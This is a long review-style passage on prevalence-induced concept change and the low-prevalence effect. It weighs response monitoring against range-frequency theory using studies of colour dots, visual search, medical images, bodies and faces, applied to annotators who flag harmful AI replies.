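Suppose an annotator usually flags about half of the replies she reads, but this week she has flagged hardly any. The model may have improved, or she may have become lax. If nobody tells her which, she may blame herself and start flagging replies she would otherwise have let through.

Drawing on earlier work by Vickers and Leary on how people control their criterion, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the category widens because people try to keep their answers steady. A person in a yes-or-no task can always judge her performance by how often she has pressed each key. When instances become rare, an unchanged criterion produces fewer "yes" answers. She may take this as a sign that her criterion has become too conservative and loosen it, which introduces an error because the criterion had not changed. Lyu and colleagues leave open whether people do this on purpose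 or without realising it.

This account, called response monitoring here, can be hard to distinguish from range-frequency theory because both can predict the same boundary. If the annotator in the worked example lowered her boundary until she again flagged half of all replies, it would end up at 26.6, the same value the table gives for someone who judges by rank alone. A partial correction would leave it between 26.6 and 50, which range-frequency theory also allows.

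Some evidence for response monitoring comes from a task in which range and rank should have little effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had 98 people search for a letter T among Ls without feedback. A T was present on 80% of trials in some blocks and 20% in others. When Ts were rare, people made more false alarms. It is hard to see how comparison with other displays could cause this, because a display either contains a T or does not. Cox suggests that people believed they were missing targets and lowered their criterion to compensate. But a lower criterion should also have reduced misses, and Cox found no reliable change in them.

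Confidence may also matter, since people who are sure of their standard have less reason to doubt it. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger asked 81 people to sort two kinds of fictional character, Bouba and Kiki, and rate their confidence. In one group, the share of Boubas dropped from 50% to 10% after four of the 16 blocks. People who had been more confident before the drop raised fewer false alarms after it. We would expect this from response monitoring, but confident people may simply have been better at telling the characters apart, in which case they would have raised fewer false alarms whatever caused the shift.

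An earlier result counts against response monitoring as the full explanation. The students in Study 2 knew that blue dots would become less common, which could explain why they were answering "blue" less often, but they still widened the category. Lyu and colleagues reply that people often fail to allow for a base rate even when they know it. That is true, but their reply makes the account harder to refute.

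Levari's 2022 finding that extending the range of items reduces the shift is harder to explain. Making the rare items more extreme does not change how many there are, so an annotator with a fixed boundary would say "yes" exactly as rarely as before, and if a low count of "yes" answers were the only cause, the shift should have stayed the same. Wilson's model predicts some reduction, because extreme items raise the recent average and so weaken the contrast, but the expected change is small. In the worked example, stretching the upper half to 200 raises the average only from 28 to 31, whereas range-frequency theory predicts that it undoes half of the shift. A reduction as large as the one reported therefore favours range-frequency theory, unless the new items were very extreme.

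### Whether the items look different

The accounts also differ on whether replies come to seem worse to an annotator or she only becomes more willing to call them harmful. Response monitoring explains only the change in her answers. The sequential model allows for both, since contrast could alter how an item seems while repetition affects the choice of answer. Jones, Love and Maddox note that researchers have widely observed sequential effects arising in both perception and decisions.

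If J in range-frequency theory describes how items seem, and not merely which word people choose, the theory predicts that as prevalence falls, people will see finer differences among the common, mild items and distinguish less among the rare, severe ones. In the worked example, when prevalence falls from 50% to 6%, the difference in J between two mild replies ten points apart in severity rises from 0.10 to 0.144, while the difference between two severe replies ten points apart falls from 0.10 to 0.056.

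Yes-or-no answers are a poor way to tell whether a category widens because people's impressions shift or because their criterion does. Lyu and colleagues found that sensitivity (d') stayed about the same when people widened the category of blue, but this would happen if all impressions had shifted by an equal amount or if only the criterion had shifted.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference poster presented by Barbara Mühlbauer, describes an attempt to avoid the problem by having people judge how similar colours were, in sets of three, instead of categorising them. Researchers can use many such judgments to build a map that places colours close together if people find them similar. In one condition, equal numbers of colours came from the two categories, and in the other, 90% came from one category. When the researchers aligned the maps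 from the two conditions, the distances between colours differed.

Response monitoring can't explain that result, because people who never answer "blue" have no count of "blue" answers to monitor. A change in the criterion for blue can't explain it either. The result suggests that the mix of items affects how people see or represent colours, not only how they name them. This effect may still be too small to produce the whole shift in categorisation. People also have response habits when they judge similarity, and a changed similarity map supports range-frequency theory in particular only if distances grew among the common colours and shrank among the rare ones.

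The same poster compares range-frequency theory with criterion-setting theory (Treisman and Williams, 1984). In criterion-setting theory, people adjust their criterion slightly after every judgment, partly towards the level of recent items and partly so as to repeat recent answers, which makes it closely related to Wilson's model. Range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory could both predict how quickly and how far people's boundary for blue moved, so the categorisation data do little to decide between them. Only the similarity task gives a reason to prefer a theory that involves more than the criterion.

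Asking annotators for a severity score instead of a yes or no would reveal the difference. If only the criterion for "harmful" moves, scores should stay the same, and a developer could recover the old standard from them. If replies come to seem worse, the scores will rise too. Parducci designed range-frequency theory to explain ratings on scales, so on his account the scores should rise.

### How quickly the shift should come and go

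Range-frequency theory doesn't predict how quickly judgments shift unless one adds an assumption about how many earlier items a person compares each new item with. Suppose an annotator compares each reply with the last 100. Fifty replies after a sudden drop in prevalence from 50% to 6%, her remembered prevalence is 28%, which puts her boundary at 41.0, nearly 60% of the way to its new position. After 100 replies the shift is complete. If prevalence then returned to 50%, reversing the shift would take another 100 replies. If she compared each reply with the last 1,000 instead, both the shift and its reversal would take ten times as long.

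People can form categories from only a few items. Zhang and colleagues asked 27 people to sort whole numbers into five ordered bins, 30 numbers at a time, and another 26 to do the same with segments of a circle. After only five items, people were already using the bins differently depending on whether the numbers clustered in the middle or at the low end. The way they had filled the bins after five or ten items also tended to persist to the thirtieth. Some of that persistence is built in, because the final count includes the early items. The screen also showed each bin's running average, which annotators don't have. Still, the pattern suggests that a standard could form in the first few minutes of a session and then be slow to change, which a simple moving window of recent items would not predict.

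In the sequential model, the speed of the shift depends on λ. Devine and colleagues estimated λ at about 0.45 for young adults' past answers in the dot task, which means an answer retains only 4% of its initial influence four judgments later. If the influence of past items faded as fast, the shift would appear within a handful of judgments and disappear just as quickly when severe items came back. But past items have their own λ, which could be much closer to 1. At 0.98, an item takes 34 judgments to lose half of its influence. With either value, the model can't account for a shift that builds up over months. An annotator's standard at the end of a long day would reflect the last few hundred replies she judged at most, and it would return to normal soon after the mix of replies did.

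Response monitoring can start almost as soon if the change is sharp. Someone who expects to say "yes" half the time has only about a 1% chance of saying it at most once in ten trials, so ten answers could be enough to make her uneasy. A slow change is much harder to notice. After the first step in Study 1, from 50% to 40%, a student with a fixed boundary would say "blue" about 20 times in 50 trials instead of 25, which is well within chance variation. If her idea of a normal number of "yes" answers adjusts as prevalence falls, a slow enough decline might never trigger a correction. Range-frequency theory and the sequential model, by contrast, predict a shift however slowly prevalence falls.

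The original experiments can't distinguish between these timetables. Levari and colleagues compared the start of each session with its end. In Study 4, both the gradual and the abrupt group had spent a long time at 6% prevalence by the end, so all three accounts predict that the groups would look alike. All three also predict the narrowing in Study 5, where instances of the category became common.

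There is some evidence that standards outlast the conditions that produced them. Lyu and colleagues had some participants judge colours or shapes first with feedback and then without it. These participants kept the strict standard they had acquired at 10% prevalence in the next part of the experiment, even though prevalence had returned to 50%. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of images of skin lesions, also reports that prevalence and feedback in one block had persistent effects on the next. A λ of 0.45 can't produce carry-over on that scale. But participants in both studies received feedback, and a standard learned from correct answers may last longer than one that drifted without them.

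These explanations could be tested on an annotator who joins a queue in which harmful replies are already rare. Range-frequency theory predicts that she will have a wide category almost from her first day, because borderline replies rank high among the ones she sees. The sequential model predicts the same. Under response monitoring, the result depends on how many "yes" answers she considers normal. She will widen the category too if she expects about half her answers to be "yes", but if she bases her expectation on her first few hundred replies, she will notice no drop in "yes" answers and have no reason to change. Study 5 allows a rough version of this test, because its students began with only 6% blue dots and their opening answers could be compared with those of students who began at 50%. With about 11 people in the group, only a large difference would be convincing.

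## When rarity makes people miss instances instead

Psychologists had studied rare targets for decades before anyone reported that people widen a category as its instances become rare. They had usually found the opposite, called the low-prevalence effect. An annotator who showed this effect would miss a larger share of harmful replies as those replies became rarer.

### Searching for rare targets

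The best-known experiments come from research on security and medical screening, where people look for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched displays somewhat like the ones baggage screeners see, and learned after each answer whether they had been right. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Another experiment used X-ray scans of bags, some with a gun or knife inside. People missed about 7% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one and 30% when 2% did, according to Live Science's *Airport Security Unlikely to Spot Hard-to-Find Weapons*.

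Someone searching a bag of many objects has to decide when to stop looking, a decision that isn't needed when judging a single dot. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore describe search with both a criterion and a quitting threshold, which is how long someone looks before answering "no". When weapons are rare, people raise their criterion and also give up sooner. Eye-movement research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that they look at fewer objects in each image. Someone who never looks at the gun will miss it however liberal her criterion is. An annotator looking for one dangerous instruction in a long reply is searching in this sense, while reading a two-sentence reply is closer to judging a dot.

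Some misses have a simpler cause. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often saw the target but pressed the "no" key out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and other objects. Half of them could press an extra key to take back their previous answer.

| Prevalence of tools | Missed without the extra key | Missed with the extra key |
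|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance, so many of the extra misses seem to have been slips of the finger. But this search was easy, and people reported a tool on fewer than 1% of the displays that had none. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave people a similar chance to correct themselves in a harder search for weapons in baggage, people still missed many of the rare weapons.

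Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback. Before each set of 200 displays, they told people whether prevalence would be high, medium or low, and warned them not to answer "no" automatically. Among people who couldn't correct their answers, the miss rate was still three times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%.

Haste doesn't explain all of the misses either. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes the summary of an experiment in which Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of simulated bags. People made more false alarms, so their criterion had become more liberal, but they did not answer "yes" any faster. The criterion can therefore shift without people rushing their most frequent answer.

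### Combining the search experiments

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a search in which 40% to 60% of displays contained a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation, which lets researchers combine results from different tasks.

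For the criterion, the average g was −1.80, with a 95% interval from −2.14 to −1.46. Caruso and colleagues subtracted the criterion at low prevalence from the criterion at medium prevalence, so a negative g means that people were more conservative, or less willing to say "yes", when targets were rare. A shift of 1.8 standard deviations is very large. The experiments varied a good deal, but the range in which they expect a new experiment's result to fall, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative. Sensitivity, which is how well people told targets from other things, showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

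The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. The difference was b = −0.969, nearly one standard deviation, but its interval runs from −1.86 to −0.08, so the true figure could be small. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such regressions and only two were significant, when about one would be by chance alone. But they had set out to test the effect of feedback, which makes a fluke less likely than if they had found the result without looking for it. A more serious weakness is that they mostly compared separate experiments, which differed in more than feedback.

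People still tend to miss rare targets when they search without feedback. The sizes of the separate analyses imply that 34 of the 62 comparisons had no feedback, 22 had feedback on every trial and six had feedback only after a block of trials. If every comparison counted equally, the average shift would be about −1.5 without feedback and −2.4 with feedback on every trial. These figures are rough because the meta-analysis weights its comparisons, but even the smaller one is a large shift in the conservative direction, so withholding feedback doesn't normally make people report too many targets.

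The main exception so far is Cox's letter search, in which people without feedback made more false alarms when Ts were rare but did not miss more of them. A separate group of 106 people given feedback showed the usual effect, missing more Ts and giving up sooner on displays without one. Ts were present on 20% of trials in the low-prevalence blocks, compared with 2% to 5% in most of the meta-analysis's low-prevalence conditions. Perhaps people without feedback start to miss more targets only when targets are very scarce, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Song and Wolfe (2024) also found a low-prevalence effect for road hazards only when they gave feedback. Without feedback, people were more willing to report a hazard, but not by enough to count as a widening category.

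The true average may also be closer to zero than −1.80. Smaller, less precise studies reported larger shifts, which is what we would see if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a likelier explanation, and add that a few unpublished null results could not cancel such a large effect. The second point is convincing, but real differences and publication bias could both be at work. The standard error of g also grows with g itself, so very large effects can produce some of this pattern without any bias. Missing data are a further problem, since fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met the inclusion criteria came with usable figures.

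### The same dots, with and without feedback

Searching for a gun and judging a dot differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. In 2021 Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, kept the dots and varied the feedback. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51, excluding the rest for reasons such as giving the same answer to every dot.

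Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, in one order or the other. In both parts, half of the first 200 dots came from the bluer half of the range. That share then dropped without notice to 10% for the remaining 400. In the feedback part, the correct answer was "blue" for every dot from the bluer half and "not blue" for every other dot.

Without feedback, people called more of the in-between dots blue after the drop in prevalence, as in the original experiments. With feedback, the same people called fewer dots blue at every point in the range, including some of the clearest blues. Sensitivity barely changed in either case. The shift seems to have been larger with feedback. In a pilot, it was about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 without feedback.

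Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 48 people, using shapes that ranged from very bumpy ("Kiki") to very rounded ("Bouba"), and made Boubas rare. People again narrowed the Bouba category when they had feedback. Without feedback, they widened it only if they did that part first. Those who had feedback first kept their strict standard. With colours, people who had feedback first still widened the blue category in the part without feedback as blue dots became rare.

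Before they started, people in the shape experiment read definitions of both categories and saw two examples of each. A total lack of guidance therefore can't explain the widening among those who began without feedback, although a short definition of an invented word gives much less guidance than a content policy. In further experiments, Lyu and colleagues changed the colours, used textures instead of plain colours, changed how people responded, and added or removed examples. Unlike feedback, none of these changes reversed the direction of the shift.

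### Why feedback reverses the shift

Feedback shows people their errors, and when instances are rare, most errors are false alarms. At her original criterion of zero, the invented annotator made as many misses as false alarms when half of the replies were harmful. When 50 in 1,000 are harmful, the same criterion produces 8 misses and 152 false alarms. If someone corrected her after each reply, she would hear about 19 false alarms for every miss. The obvious response is to become stricter about what she calls harmful.

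Suppose she raises her criterion until misses and false alarms are equally common, which is roughly what Lyu and colleagues think people are trying to do, probably without conscious thought. Her criterion will then be about 0.96, and she will make about 24 misses and 24 false alarms. Her total errors will have fallen from 160 to 48, so the feedback will show an improvement, but she will miss nearly half of the harmful replies, up from 16%.

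Without feedback, she can't count her errors. She can only notice that she now labels 194 replies in a thousand harmful, down from 500. On the response-monitoring account, that drop would lead her to loosen her standard, whereas information about her errors would lead her to tighten it.

In the colour task, people also learn from the feedback where the researchers have put the boundary. Lyu and colleagues note that people's boundaries were more alike with feedback than without it. Learning a fixed boundary could stop the category from widening, but it can't explain why people began to reject dots that the feedback counted as blue. They must also have reacted to how rare blue dots were or to the kind of errors they were making.

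Experiments with false feedback support the idea that people respond to the errors they believe they are making. Schwark and colleagues told people in a search task that they had missed targets when they had not, and these people became more willing to say "yes". In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) exaggerated the number of misses in summaries given to people screening mammograms for cancer. According to Caruso and colleagues, these people became too liberal even though cancers were rare. Accurate feedback makes people conservative at low prevalence because of its content, and feedback with different content can make them more liberal.

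The timing of feedback may matter too. In the meta-analysis, feedback on every trial enlarged the conservative shift, but summaries at the end of a block did not. However, all six estimates came from one publication, so it is too early to conclude that a weekly accuracy score protects annotators from the low-prevalence effect.

### Blood cells, moles and hip fractures

Researchers have repeated these experiments with medical images, which some people judge as part of their jobs. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. Most of the professionals were laboratory technologists. As in the colour experiment, everyone did one part with feedback and one without, and nobody knew the prevalence, which fell from 50% to 20% after 120 images.

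With feedback, both groups became more conservative when blast cells were rare. The professionals shifted less, perhaps because they already had a firmer standard. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably. Among participants who began without feedback, the novices' criterion went from 0.04 to −0.09, a slight liberal shift that could easily be chance, and the professionals' went from 0.37 to 0.31. The professionals had been conservative from the start, possibly because they were used to seeing few blast cells at work.

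If range-frequency theory is right, the fact that prevalence fell only to 20% is not a good explanation for the category's failure to widen. With equal weight on position and rank, the formula in the previous section puts the boundary at 38.5 for a prevalence of 20% and at 35.7 for 10%, so a drop to 20% should produce about four-fifths of the shift that a drop to 10% would. A better explanation is that the novices' training kept their standard from shifting. Before the experiment, they had practised with feedback on equal numbers of blast and normal cells until they got 16 of the last 20 right. The professionals had no such practice, but their years of training may have had the same effect. The groups were also small, with 13 novices and 9 professionals starting without feedback, so a modest widening could have gone unnoticed.

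The skin-lesion study described in *How one block of trials influences the next* doesn't have this problem of small numbers. Wolfe collected judgments from 803 people, over 300 of them medical students, through an app that runs image-labelling contests with cash prizes. They saw blocks of 80 images and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up either 50% or 20% of a block. With feedback, people were clearly less willing to call an image a melanoma in the 20% blocks, and they missed more melanomas. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%. This means people were slightly more willing to call an image a melanoma when melanomas were rarer, but the difference is so small that it may not be real, so rarity widens this category very weakly, if at all.

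People came back over six days, so Wolfe could test how long a shift in their standard lasts. A block with feedback at 20% prevalence made them more conservative in their next block, and one at 50% made them more liberal. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it showed no sign of fading even after a day or more. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block, but they had hardly shifted anyone's standard, so this doesn't show that a standard that shifts without feedback soon returns to normal.

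Expertise had little influence in that study, although it included only one dermatologist. In another medical study, experts' and novices' judgments shifted in opposite directions. In *Hip fracture or not?*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) sent doctors and medical students sets of 50 hip X-rays in which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture. They gave no feedback and did not say how many fractures to expect. Radiologists, orthopaedists and emergency doctors, who see hip fractures in their daily work, counted as experts and everyone else as novices.

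| Group | Missed fractures, 80% prevalence | Missed fractures, 20% prevalence | False alarms, 80% prevalence | False alarms, 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 19.7% | 23.6% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| Novices | 27.9% | 24.6% | 27.7% | 29.9% |

When fractures were rare, experts missed more of them and novices raised more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts have learned how often fractures really occur, while novices may assume that about half of the images show one. A novice who expects 25 fractures and finds 10 has reason to recheck the doubtful images, as response monitoring would predict.

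The evidence for this reversal is thin. The difference between the groups' shifts was barely significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's own shift was significant. The two sets shared only 15 images, so a few misleading X-rays in one of them could have produced changes of this size. Fifty-eight participants completed both sets, and the main analysis treated their two results as if they came from different people. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone whose accuracy was below 60%, which in the set with few fractures would mostly remove people who reported too many fractures. The novices still shifted in the liberal direction.

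### Faces and fingerprints

Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, but it is often hard to see. Researchers usually make mismatches rare, as they are among real travellers showing passports. With feedback, people then accept more of the mismatched pairs, which is the low-prevalence effect again. When people get neither feedback nor information about how common mismatches are, results vary. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, Davis and colleagues found a liberal shift, Papesh and colleagues found a small one, with fewer misses and more false alarms, and Weatherford and colleagues found no significant change.

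Lyu and colleagues report that Growns and Kukucka (2021) found a clear low-prevalence effect in a fingerprint-matching task with feedback, and no shift in either direction without it. Across medical images, faces and fingerprints, feedback fairly reliably produces a conservative shift. Removing feedback usually eliminates that shift but only sometimes widens the category.

### When people know how rare the target is

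Feedback teaches people the prevalence indirectly, since someone who keeps saying "no" and keeps hearing that she is right will conclude that targets are rare. Telling her the prevalence could have the same effect. Trueblood and colleagues (2021) told novices and experts the prevalence of blast cells at the start of each block and gave no feedback on individual images. Both groups were less willing to label a cell a blast when blast cells were rare. The later blood-cell study didn't tell participants the prevalence and found no reliable shift without feedback, so knowing the prevalence may be enough to produce the low-prevalence effect.

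People can also learn the prevalence from their work. Evans and colleagues added images with known answers to the normal workload of medical staff, who received no feedback on them but knew that disease was rare among their patients. In one of these studies, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, radiologists missed many more cancers in their daily work than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

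A wrong expectation can still affect judgments. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes an experiment in which Cox and colleagues told some people that each display contained "one or two" targets and others that it contained "up to two". Every display contained at least one. People who were told "up to two" made more errors because they sometimes concluded that a display had no targets.

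In Study 2 by Levari and colleagues, by contrast, students widened the category of blue despite an accurate forecast. But they were not told how rare blue dots would become, and someone who expects a drop from 50% to 30% may still be surprised by 6%. The task could also matter. A person who knows that blast cells are rare has reason to think a borderline cell is probably normal. If she judges "blue" by how a dot looks to her, the number of other blue dots gives her no information about this one. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* also reports that expectations formed from experience affect search differently from those given as instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that announcing the harm rate would move annotators' standards as far as correcting their labels would, or even in the same direction.

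### Which way rarity pushes

Lyu and colleagues suggest that the category widens most reliably when people have no feedback, don't know the prevalence and have no clear reference standard (an agreed way to tell which answer is right). They also note that nobody has systematically tested how much a clear standard matters. Tasks with a clear standard are often searches, while tasks without one usually involve judging a single item, so either the standard or the type of task could explain the different results. Harm judgments with a written policy probably belong among tasks with a partial standard, where results without feedback are least consistent.

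The table shows which way the criterion moved under each of these conditions when instances became rare. A liberal shift means a wider category, and a conservative shift means more misses. An asterisk marks a result from one study, and a dash marks a combination with no result here.

| Task and people | Search or single item | Clear standard | Prevalence known | Without feedback | With feedback on every trial |
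|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, objects or weapons | Search | Yes | Varies | Conservative on average, but more false alarms in one letter search | Conservative, and more strongly |
| Disease in clinical images, experts at work | Search | Partly | Yes, from experience | Conservative | — |
| Blast cells, novices and experts | Single item | Partly | Yes | Conservative* | — |
| Blast cells, novices and experts | Single item | Partly | No | No reliable shift* | Conservative, less so in experts* |
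| Skin lesions, mixed expertise | Single item | Partly | No | No reliable shift* | Conservative* |
| Hip fractures, experts | Single item | Partly | Not announced | Conservative, on weak evidence* | — |
| Hip fractures, novices | Single item | Partly | No | Liberal, on weak evidence* | — |
| Pairs of faces | Single item | Partly | No | Liberal in two studies, no shift in one | Conservative |
| Fingerprints | Single item | Partly | No | No reliable shift* | Conservative* |
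| Rounded shapes, novices | Single item | No | No | Liberal, unless feedback came first* | Conservative* |
| Blue dots, novices | Single item | No | No | Liberal | Conservative* |
| Blue dots, novices | Single item | No | Told they would become rarer | Liberal* | — |
| Research proposals, young adults | Single item | No | No | Liberal | — |

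## Which judgments and which people show the effect

Harm is a social and moral concept, so experiments with blue dots are weak evidence of how people judge it. The closest evidence so far is from Levari and colleagues, who found that students rejected more research proposals when unethical ones became rare. Devine and colleagues later found the same in young adults, but Levari was an author of both papers. Researchers have since looked for the shift in judgments of mental illness, bodies and faces, with mixed results.

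### Mental illness

In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) adapted the ethics task for 138 German students, none of whom studied medicine or psychology. Each student read 240 short statements about an unnamed person and decided whether each one described part of a mental illness. The clear cases, such as a person who can't tell whether things are real or only in their mind, came from a diagnostic manual. The ambiguous cases were milder, such as a person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw. The healthy cases included a person who smacks their lips while eating. A sample of 1,031 people in Germany had already rated how far each statement represented mental illness.

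In the stable group, a third of the statements described clear illness throughout the session. In the other group, that share fell from a third to about 4%, on the same schedule as in the ethics study. Over the session, the odds of a "mental illness" answer rose 1.66 times as much in the other group as in the stable group. If the stable group called a statement an illness half the time, an odds ratio of 1.66 would mean the other group did so 62% of the time.

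This is weak support. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 2.5, so the true effect could be tiny. Speerforck and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and chose their statistical model by how well it fitted the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. They also report a power of about 65%, meaning that if the true effect equalled their estimate, a repeat of the same size would reach significance about two times in three. But they calculated this from their own result, so it mostly restates the p-value of 0.02. The real chance that a repeat would reach significance is probably lower, because small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects.

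The two groups may also have differed from the start. In the model, the group with falling prevalence is 0.33 log odds below the stable group (p = 0.04). If the trial number ran from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients suggests, about two-thirds of the apparent widening only brought this group up to the stable group's level. By the end it would have been 0.18 log odds above the stable group, or roughly 54% against 50%. The study still deserves some weight, because it used written statements and was done by researchers who had no part in the original work.

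### Bodies

Most people already have opinions about body size before they take part in an experiment. For *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* (2022), Devine, Germain and colleagues asked 419 women aged 18 to 28 to judge whether 800 computer-generated images of women's bodies, each shown for half a second, were overweight. For 206 of the women, 50% of the images came from the thinner half of the set throughout. For the other 213, that share rose to 94%, so heavier bodies became rare.

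The result matched the preregistered prediction, with a coefficient of 3.85 (3.10 to 4.61). For example, one body had a body mass index (BMI) of 23.35, which is in the normal range. The share of "overweight" answers for this body rose from 11% to 25% in the group that saw more and more thin bodies, and from 8% to 9% in the stable group.

That 25% is 20 answers out of 80. Clearer Thinking discovered this after repeating the experiment with 201 women and getting a coefficient of only 0.53 (−0.38 to 1.43, p = 0.26). The original researchers had divided the images at a BMI of about 20, expecting bodies near that point to be the most ambiguous. But nearly everyone called those bodies "not overweight" and disagreed about heavier ones. The heavier bodies were in the half that became rare, so the women in the experimental group hardly saw them in the last 200 trials. Clearer Thinking concluded that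 its replication was too small for such an insensitive design and was not strong evidence against the effect.

Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the two intervals are far from overlapping. If the repeat's interval is right, a true coefficient of 3.85 would have been easy to detect. The problem may be the coefficient, which was a poor guide to how far the category of blue widened and here also seems to pick up noise from very heavy bodies that people rarely saw. The answers to the ambiguous images agree much better. This table gives the share of "overweight" answers in the last 200 trials.

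| BMI | Original, thin bodies common | Original, stable | Repeat, thin bodies common | Repeat, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.55 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 23.35 | 25% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| 25.37 | 28% | 22% | 34% | 25% |
| 27.37 | 44% | 35% | 43% | 36% |
| 29.57 | 54% | 52% | 69% | 53% |
| 31.84 | 61% | 57% | 60% | 59% |
| Average | 37% | 30% | 38% | 31% |

In both experiments, the women who saw mostly thin bodies were more likely to call each of the six images overweight, by an average of 7 percentage points. The comparison is rough because it rests on 506 answers from the experimental group in the original and 245 in the repeat, and doesn't adjust for initial differences between the groups. But it suggests a modest shift in both samples.

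In a reply to Transparent Replications (2024), the Clearer Thinking project that ran the replication, three of the original researchers defended their finding with a Bayesian reanalysis of the new data. It gave an 87% chance that the coefficient was above zero, which is mild support. They also took a Bayes factor of 11.7 as strong evidence that the coefficient was not zero, but they seem to have read it backwards. Their code compares how plausible a value of exactly zero is after seeing the data with how plausible it was before, so a figure above 1 favours zero. A rough calculation from the published estimate also gives about 11 in favour of zero. Still, this is not good evidence against the effect, because the analysis began by treating coefficients of 10 or more as quite possible, and a Bayes factor based on that assumption can favour zero even when there is a modest effect.

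The reply also pools the two data sets, which gives a coefficient of 2.49 (1.93 to 3.06) for 620 women. This pooled figure is close to a weighted average of 3.85 and 0.53, so it doesn't show how much the two data sets differ.

Devine, Germain and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*, then ran an experiment with 164 young men. As muscular male bodies became more common, the men increasingly judged average bodies as not muscular. Their judgments of which bodies were overweight showed no such shift. Albrecht and Spektor mention only the overweight result when they describe the effect as present for women's bodies and absent for men's. However, a significant result for muscularity and a non-significant one for overweight don't show that the two judgments differ.

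The men's study also used a drift–diffusion model, which treats a decision as gathering evidence until there is enough to answer. In the model, the shift came from the men responding less cautiously to muscular bodies, meaning that they answered on less evidence. This suggests that the change was more in how they decided than in what they saw.

Pictures of bodies are an imperfect stand-in for harmful text because people who have looked at thin bodies for a while tend to see the next body as heavier. In their study of women, Devine and colleagues argue that this visual after-effect did not cause the shift in judgments, because the women judged images throughout rather than just watching them. But 94% of the images in the last 450 trials were thin, and people can adapt to what they see while they judge it. A better argument is that the shift also occurs in judgments of text, where there is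 nothing to adapt to visually. Devine and colleagues cite judgments of research proposals and Levari's 2022 work, which found the shift in judgments of whether news stories were true.

### Angry faces

McDonagh and Sweeny (2025) reported a null result in *Biased judgments of emotion are resistant to changes*. Student participants saw one face or a crowd of four for a tenth of a second and answered "angry" or "happy", without feedback. In two of the three experiments, anger appeared in 75% of the trials in one block and 25% in the other.

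In the first experiment, half of the faces were almost neutral, with only 2% of a full expression. A face with 2% anger is angrier than a quarter of the faces when anger is common and three-quarters of them when it is rare. Range-frequency theory therefore predicts a clear shift, with people calling that face angry more often when anger is rare. The 90 students showed no overall change. Those who saw the high-anger block first seemed to shift in the opposite direction, answering "angry" more readily when anger was common. The paper treats that comparison as significant, but its t value of 1.31 is too small.

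In the third experiment, McDonagh and Sweeny told some of the 147 students the true share of angry faces, others a false share, and the rest nothing. Prevalence again made no difference (p = 0.91), whatever the students had been told.

These experiments differ too much from the threatening-faces study by Levari and colleagues to count as a replication. The students chose between two named emotions, the faces came in only four strengths, and anger never fell below 25%. The paper also reports the same F values for sensitivity and for the criterion in the first experiment. Two different measures would be very unlikely to produce identical values, so one set is probably a mistake. The null result is evidence against a shift that appears in every judgment of faces, but weaker evidence than its 328 participants would suggest.

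McDonagh and Sweeny found a steady tendency to answer "angry", which was stronger for crowds and faint expressions. Their explanation is that overlooking an angry person is usually worse than mistaking a friendly one for angry. They suggest that people may keep such a bias fixed, even during a short run of mostly happy faces, because it protects them.

Other studies of faces do report shifts. Albrecht and Spektor cite work by Plate and colleagues in which adults and children moved their boundaries between emotions when feedback stopped and the mix of emotions changed. *Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions*, an undated abstract, describes 300 people who rated faces or objects for masculinity and femininity. Those who saw only masculine or only feminine examples rated them as less typical of that gender than people who saw both did. The abstract adds little because it gives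 no statistics, and never seeing a feminine face is different from seeing fewer and fewer of them.

### Older adults and other individual differences

Most participants in these experiments were students or other young adults. Older adults might shift more if they rely more on their surroundings when making decisions, or less if their concepts have become more rigid, so Devine and colleagues tested them in 2020. The older adults shifted less than young adults when judging both colours and research proposals.

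The sequential model attributes part of this to older adults' stronger tendency to repeat their answers, at least for colours. In a later abstract, Ammalainen and Eppinger describe older adults as not susceptible to the effect. This goes further than the 2020 result, because a group that shows no significant change may still have changed a little.

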